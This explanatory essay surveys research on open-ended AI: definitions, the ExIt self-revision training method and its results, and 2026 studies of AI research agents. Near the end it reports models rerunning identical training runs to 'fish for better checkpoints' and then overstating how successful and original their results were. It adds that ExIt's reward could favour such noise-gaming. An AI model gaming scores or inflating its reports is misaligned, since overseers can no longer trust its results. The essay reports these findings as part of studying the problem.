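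The novelty condition is weaker than it looks because it requires surprise to grow, but not by any minimum amount. Errors of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on satisfy it even though they never reach 2, so a system could qualify while its output changed less and less. In practice, someone would have to decide how much novelty is enough, perhaps by asking people or a language model to judge, as Hughes and colleagues suggest.

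### Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues support the claim in the paper's title by arguing that artificial superhuman intelligence must be capable of open-ended invention. They reason that people and societies gain knowledge and technology through such invention, and that artificial superhuman intelligence can, by definition, do a wide range of tasks better than any human.

This works if invention is among the tasks. The argument does not rule out an AI system that outperforms every human at a long but fixed list of jobs and never invents anything, which would be superhuman in a weaker sense. The choice of observer is also a problem. An AI system that made discoveries no human could follow might well be superhuman, but people could not learn from its output, so by the paper's definition it would not be open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues accept that such a system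 could still be open-ended with itself as the observer. The claim that superhuman AI must be open-ended for humans is therefore partly a claim about which kind of superhuman AI would be useful.

Foundation models, the large models behind chatbots, learned mostly from fixed collections of human data. Hughes and colleagues predicted that scaling up this passive training alone would not produce superhuman AI, and that improvement from it "will soon plateau". They acknowledged that a sufficient dataset could exist in principle, since any superhuman system will have learned from a finite amount of data, but they doubted that anyone could collect it efficiently in advance. People seldom record in full how they develop ideas and inventions, and the most useful next experience depends on what the system has already produced. Hughes and colleagues thought a system would do better to propose hypotheses,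 test them and learn from the results.

One objection is that developers already retrain their models on new data, including conversations with users, so the data are not fixed. Hughes and colleagues agree and treat this as a starting point. They suggest that models could set their own tasks, practise on the live web or in learned simulators, and improve programs by mutation and selection. The prediction is hard to test because it covers only passive data and scale, so progress by models that also learn by trial and error does not refute it.

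### Where the two positions part

Jiang assesses a learner by the tasks it can do, and he and his coauthors held in 2022 that novelty and capability are in general unrelated. The DeepMind definition contains no measure of capability. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended because it kept finding strategies that surprised experts and taught them something. But AlphaGo can only play Go. They recognise this limit, as Jiang does, and treat generality and open-endedness as separate properties that a superhuman system would have to combine.

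They disagree more about systems that have stopped learning. Hughes and colleagues describe current foundation models as general but not open-ended. For Jiang, a model that has stopped improving is not an IGI, and so not a general intelligence.

"Learnable" also means different things in the two accounts. In Jiang's search criterion, a task is valuable if the AI system can learn from it, whereas the DeepMind definition requires the observer to learn. An AI system that designs better and better drugs by reasoning that no chemist can follow could count as an IGI, because it keeps passing new tests that people care about, but its designs would not be open-ended for the chemists. Jiang's approach makes progress easier to check, since a drug either works or does not, while the DeepMind approach makes human understanding part of the goal.

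### Safety as part of the definition

That choice shapes how Hughes and colleagues discuss safety. If people cannot understand a system's discoveries, they cannot supervise it, and by the paper's definition it is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore expect work on interpreting and explaining AI systems to make open-ended systems more useful as well as safer. They call their safety requirements minimum specifications for any system worth building.

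An open-ended system may be hard to control even if people understand it. It often has no clear objective that its designers could edit, and its output is unpredictable by design. It might produce only obscure theorems or useless proteins. If it acts in the real world, its exploration could do harm before anyone has judged the results. Its inventions could also have dangerous uses. Hughes and colleagues point to methods that keep exploring agents away from dangerous actions or penalize side effects, and to human feedback on what the system should pursue. They concede that nobody knows how to steer such a system towards a goal effectively while keeping it open-ended.

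They also consider effects that would not be visible in any single component. Institutions might adapt too slowly to a stream of new technologies, or feedback between automated systems might cause sudden failures like stock-market flash crashes. Two systems that are open-ended on their own could interact in a way that stops progress in both. Because some of these problems will be unforeseeable, Hughes and colleagues want safety measures that improve in response to failures. Their discussion is much broader than the single paragraph on risks in the journal version of Jiang's paper, but it lists research problems and offers few solutions.

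Meeting the definition does not make a system safe. A steady supply of new cyberattacks could surprise security experts and teach them something each time, which would make it both novel and learnable. Someone still has to decide which discoveries are worth having. Michael Dennis, one of the paper's two lead authors, now focuses on safe and controllable open-ended systems, according to his MATS profile.

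### The programme after 2024

In *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, an invited talk at ICLR 2025, Rocktäschel presented large world models that generate varied environments for training agents, and argued that combining open-endedness with foundation models could automate innovation. By April 2026 he had left DeepMind and founded Recursive Superintelligence with Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce (Pratty, *Four-month-old Recursive Superintelligence raises $500m*, 2026). The company launched publicly in May with $650 million. It aims to build AI that improves itself through "open-ended algorithms that drive endless innovation" (company statement, quoted in Tech.eu, *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise*, 2026). It had published no concrete technical results by then, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive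 emerges from stealth with $650 million*.

Roberta Raileanu (2026), who co-authored Rainbow Teaming and mentored Jiang at FAIR, states in her CV that she has led DeepMind's open-endedness team since October 2025. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing* (2026) reports a talk in which she described DiscoBench, a generator of more than 400 million AI research tasks. In early results, agents trained on more tasks, and more varied ones, did better on unseen tasks. She thought the harder problem was judging which discoveries are worth pursuing, since researchers have good search methods only for things they can measure. Her stopgap is to have a language model guess what people would find interesting.

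## 2025–2026: Language models that improve their own answers

Jiang, Lupu and Bachrach (2025) trained language models to revise their own work in *Bootstrapping Task Spaces for Self-Improvement*. Their method, Exploratory Iteration (ExIt), treats each answer as the possible start of a new task. It works only where a computer can mark the answers, so Raileanu's remark about measurement applies here too. The paper lists Jiang at Meta Superintelligence Labs and appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026.

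### From answers to tasks

Teaching revision the obvious way, by having the model revise its answer several times in every practice attempt, takes a lot of computation. If the number of revisions varies at random between 1 and 16, the model has to generate about 8.5 times as much text on average. The model also never practises more revisions than the maximum set in advance.

ExIt trains on one revision at a time. It keeps a buffer of earlier attempts, each stored with the original problem and any conversation that led up to it. In the maths experiments, half the training episodes start from a stored attempt (once the buffer has enough of them) and the rest from a fresh problem. The model writes eight responses to the same prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward r. The training algorithm, GRPO, then compares the eight with one another:

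A = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. The variance of the same eight rewards is the starting point's score S, which indicates how much the model can still learn from that starting point. When rewards are only 1 or 0 and a share p of the responses is right, S = p(1 − p). This peaks at 0.25, when the model succeeds half the time, and is zero when the model always succeeds or always fails. PLR used prediction errors for the same purpose. The variance needs no extra computation because GRPO already generates the eight responses.

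ExIt adds the new response to the buffer as another starting point. The response has no score yet, so it inherits the score of the attempt it came from. Higher-scoring attempts are more likely to be selected again, and ExIt removes the lowest-scoring ones when the buffer is full. In a conversation with several turns, ExIt can also go back to an earlier turn and continue from there.

### One problem through three rounds

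Jiang and colleagues give a training example about finding the largest number of teams that can tie for the most wins in a tournament where six teams each play every other team once. The answer is five. The 15 wins can't be divided evenly among six teams, but five teams can tie if each beats the sixth and wins two of its four games against the other tied teams. The model first answered 4, then answered 5 when asked to improve its response.

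With invented success counts, ExIt might handle the problem like this:

| Round | Starting point | Right answers out of 8 | Score S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem alone | 2 | 0.19 |
| 2 | The problem and the answer 4 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | The problem and the answer 5 | 8 | 0 |

After round 1, one of the wrong answers enters the buffer with a score of 0.19. In round 2 the model tries to improve it and succeeds half the time, so the score rises to 0.25 and a corrected answer also enters the buffer. In round 3 the model starts from the corrected answer and leaves it unchanged every time. Because no response is better than the others, GRPO has nothing to reinforce and the score drops to zero. The model has now practised two revisions in a row, although no episode contained more than one.

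The model's actual revision changed only the last line of its first answer. The working above that line already contained the conclusion that five teams could tie, reached by faulty reasoning, and the revision repeated that working. The checker grades only the final answer, so the revision gets full marks despite the faulty reasoning.

### Rewarding improvement and variety

In maths and tool use, a revision earns 1 if the new answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the model also earns the reward for keeping a correct answer. Machine-learning engineering has graded scores between 0 and 1. There ExIt rewards a revision for the share of the remaining gap that it closes:

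reward = max(0, (new score − old score) / (1 − old score))

Raising a program's score from 0.6 to 0.8 earns 0.5, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95. A revision that makes the program worse earns nothing.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which would fill the buffer with near-copies. ExIt therefore sometimes prompts the model for a significantly different approach instead of an improvement, with a probability of 0.2 in maths. The full version also converts each response into a list of numbers and multiplies A by the response's distance from its group's average. This increases both the reward for unusual right answers and the penalty for unusual wrong ones.

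A different approach can still rely on work from the first one. In another printed example, the model had to find the probability that two cards from a 50-card deck match, and it counted 73 matching pairs out of 1,225. When asked for another approach, it subtracted 73 from 1,225 to get the number of pairs that do not match, then subtracted their probability from 1. This gave the same answer, but it would have done so even if the count of 73 had been wrong.

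### What the training achieved

For maths, Jiang and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters on 1,280 competition problems. For tool use, they trained a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on 100 tasks, such as booking travel and managing files, and tested it on 100 new ones. For machine-learning engineering, they trained another 7-billion-parameter model to write programs for three contests from the website Kaggle and tested it on three new ones. The table gives average percentage scores over three training runs, after 16 revisions (four for tool use), with gains over the first answer in brackets.

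| Training | Maths | Tool use | ML engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 17.4 (−0.4) | 60.5 (+0.1) | 4.2 (+2.4) |
| GRPO | 18.7 (+1.1) | 73.5 (−0.5) | 48.0 (+9.1) |
| GRPO, choosing tasks by score | 18.8 (+0.9) | 75.4 (+1.0) | 53.0 (+11.9) |
| The same, plus revisions | 19.6 (+1.2) | 75.5 (+3.4) | 47.8 (+9.4) |
| The same, plus requests to diverge | 20.1 (+1.6) | 76.8 (+0.6) | 57.3 (+10.1) |
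| Full ExIt | 20.4 (+2.0) | 76.4 (+1.2) | 58.6 (+8.4) |

Full ExIt beat GRPO in all three areas, but better revising explains only part of its lead. Subtracting the revision gains from the final scores shows that ExIt's first programs in machine-learning engineering scored 50.2, against 38.9 for GRPO's. Revision then improved GRPO's programs slightly more. In maths, about half of ExIt's 1.7-point lead was already there in the first answers. The revisions seem to have helped largely by serving as extra training data. Training on related tasks can help. For example, the model couldn't learn one of the Kaggle contests when it trained on that contest alone, but it made progress when it also trained on two others.

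The ability to revise carried over to longer chains. In maths, the average starting point during training was less than two revisions deep, yet on most of the test sets full ExIt was still correcting more answers than it spoiled after 16 revisions. No method helped much on the 2025 AIME, a hard American school competition. The total gain from 16 revisions was two percentage points.

### How much of the 2022 criterion it implements

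ExIt implements two of the three terms in the search criterion. Its variance score estimates learning potential, and its requests to diverge and distance bonus encourage difference. It has no grounding term because every task is an attempt at a problem that people wrote.

This keeps the training relevant but limits it to existing problems. The model can make any number of new attempts at the tournament problem, but it can't create a version with seven teams. People supplied all 1,280 maths problems and the means of checking the answers. Jiang and colleagues describe ExIt as pursuing open-ended exploration of the task space, which is fair if every attempt counts as a task. By the pass-mark definition of generality, though, a revised answer doesn't add to the tasks a model can pass, so ExIt would need a source of new problems before it could produce an IGI.

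### Does self-improvement add anything new?

A model that grades its own answers gains no information it did not already have. In *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) ask why self-improvement should help, given this limit. Their explanation, which they call sharpening, relies on language models often being better at recognizing a good answer than at producing one. Suppose a model solves a problem in one attempt out of ten and always recognizes the solution. If it makes 50 attempts, it will find a solution 99.5% of the time. Training on the answers it picks makes the solution likely at the first attempt. This saves a lot of computation on problems the model could already sometimes solve, but it doesn't help with problems the model never solves, because there is no right answer to pick.

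Huang and colleagues show that fine-tuning a model on its own selected answers has the best possible worst-case performance if the model already gives good answers often enough. Reinforcement learning can do better because it explores during training, and it can work even when that condition isn't met.

The objection concerns self-improvement without outside feedback, but ExIt's training uses a checker. The checker's mark can give the model new information, as can an error message from a program that crashes. However, a right-or-wrong mark carries at most one bit, and if all eight responses are wrong, they provide no training signal for GRPO.

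After training, the maths model revises its answers without any feedback, so its two-point gain must come from better use of information it already contains. In machine-learning engineering, the model receives error messages, and every trained version gained at least eight points. The larger gains are what one would expect if feedback matters, though the two kinds of task differ too much for a clean comparison. Jiang's wider view does not require a model to create information by itself, because tests, software tools and simulators can supply it until the model has nothing left to learn from them.

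### Starting from text or from rewards

Han, Pari and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position: General Intelligence Requires Reward-based Pretraining* that the obstacle is how developers first train language models. When they gave models algorithmic tasks in obscure programming languages, the models' reasoning transferred poorly, and they suspect that learning to predict the next word of human text ties reasoning too closely to particular knowledge. They propose teaching reasoning from scratch by reinforcement learning on a curriculum of artificial tasks. The model would see only a short stretch of text at a time, so that it could not exploit accidental patterns, and would look up facts in a separate memory.

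Minqi Jiang and his coauthors also want a curriculum, but in 2022 they hoped that models trained on human data would suggest sensible tasks for it. In *The Era of Exploration* (2025), Yiding Jiang gives a reason to keep the human text. He is a friend of Minqi Jiang and took his broad use of the word "exploration" from the 2022 paper. He describes training on text as an up-front "exploration tax" that makes good answers likely enough for reinforcement learning to find and reinforce.

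An agent without that head start faces a daunting amount of practice. If it must learn about each situation separately, the number of episodes it needs grows at least in proportion to

N × A × H² / ε²

N is the number of situations, A the number of possible actions, H the length of an episode and ε the permitted shortfall from the best return. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces has 2.5 billion possible two-piece openings, and 50,000 ways to continue each. The problem is smaller for neural networks than the formula implies, because they apply what they learn in one situation to others, and Han and colleagues propose artificial tasks to make the start of training easier. But they did not show that this approach can produce a broadly capable model. Developers have continued to train models on text first and add reinforcement learning afterwards.

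Yiding Jiang distinguishes between world sampling, which is choosing the problems to learn from, and path sampling, which is choosing what to try within a problem. Both draw on the same limited compute. If too much goes to new problems, the model learns little from each, and if too much goes to a few problems, the model memorizes them. ExIt mostly improves path sampling, since people still choose its problems.

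Compared with Minqi Jiang's 2022 paper, he is less hopeful about finding a formula for world sampling. He agrees that somebody has to say which environments matter, but thinks it may be hard to explain why practice in one helps with another. He expects people to start by writing many environments in their own fields. Programs might later learn from those examples how to write more, much as developers now select text for pretraining.

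### The forecasts of 2022–2023

Jiang's forecast that effort would move towards generating data and designing goals for exploration has held up well. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, trace how developers have trained language models after their initial training on text. In 2022 and 2023, developers fine-tuned models on example answers, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from a model of human preferences. By 2024, published recipes included rewards for answers that a computer could verify, and in 2025 DeepSeek's R1 made large-scale reinforcement learning central to this training.

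In 2026 some developers began training a separate specialist model for each field and combining them into one model. Interconnects AI counts about six specialists behind MiMo Flash v2 and more than ten behind Nemotron 3 Ultra. The combined model writes its own answers and learns from how the specialists would have written them. Much of its training data comes from models, although people still choose the fields.

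Epoch AI found in *AI capabilities progress has sped up* that the best score on its index of AI capabilities began rising about 90% faster in April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived and the use of reinforcement learning grew. The timing fits Jiang's view, but it cannot show how much of the speedup came from better training tasks and how much from more computing power.

His other forecast, that widely useful IGIs would appear soon, is harder to judge. New models from the leading companies keep passing tests that earlier ones failed, but each improvement depends on a company deciding to train another model. The company and its models improve together as one system, and people's share of the work may be shrinking. In 2026 The Decoder reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had carried out the later stages of training for a smaller model from a loosely specified prompt. It also reported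 Anthropic's estimate that people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Anthropic added that no AI system yet designs its own successor without human help.

### Can models direct their own exploration?

AI research is a good test of this question because a researcher has to decide what to find out next. Jiang co-authored two 2025 papers on AI agents that do this research, *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* and *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*. Two October 2026 studies by other researchers show how much newer models have improved.

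*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests how well models choose experiments. In each of eight machine-learning tasks, a model describes an experiment, a separate coding agent runs it, and the model reads the result and decides what to try next, with up to 40 hours of computing on one graphics processor. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, and models were compared with the best human attempt at each task. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human attempts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The efficiency of the best models has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have improved more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

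So models can already direct exploration well within a problem that someone else has set. Jaffe and Sherburn did not measure how well models choose problems. A clear score also seems to help models a great deal. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule in four tasks, the efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54. The drop was not statistically significant, and 0.54 probably understates the model's efficiency because the human experts had known the rule.

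None of the 540 final submissions that they classified contained an invented component, and the experts invented nothing either. Most of the experts' submissions combined published methods, as did most of the models' more efficient submissions.

Choosing an experiment well depends on guessing what one will learn from it, which resembles Jiang's problem of estimating learning potential. Jaffe and Sherburn therefore also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. Models have closed about half the gap between the accuracy of a crude guess, which repeats the previous experiment's score, and the limit that random variation sets on any prediction.

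The second study required the models to find the idea as well. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report that Epoch AI gave 3,000 GPU-hours each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to develop a new training technique. Epoch compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Two newer models also fell short of the human method, even though their training data probably included it.

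One invention and a handful of attempts are weak evidence of how often models could succeed elsewhere, but the way the models failed is more informative. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". In their write-ups, both then overstated how successful and original their results were.

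ExIt's reward for improvement would encourage the same behaviour in a noisy task. If rerunning an unchanged program moves its score up or down by 0.02 at random, ExIt rewards the gains and does not penalise the losses, so the average reward is positive even though the program is no better. Jiang and colleagues treated all their tasks as deterministic and left noisy ones to future work.
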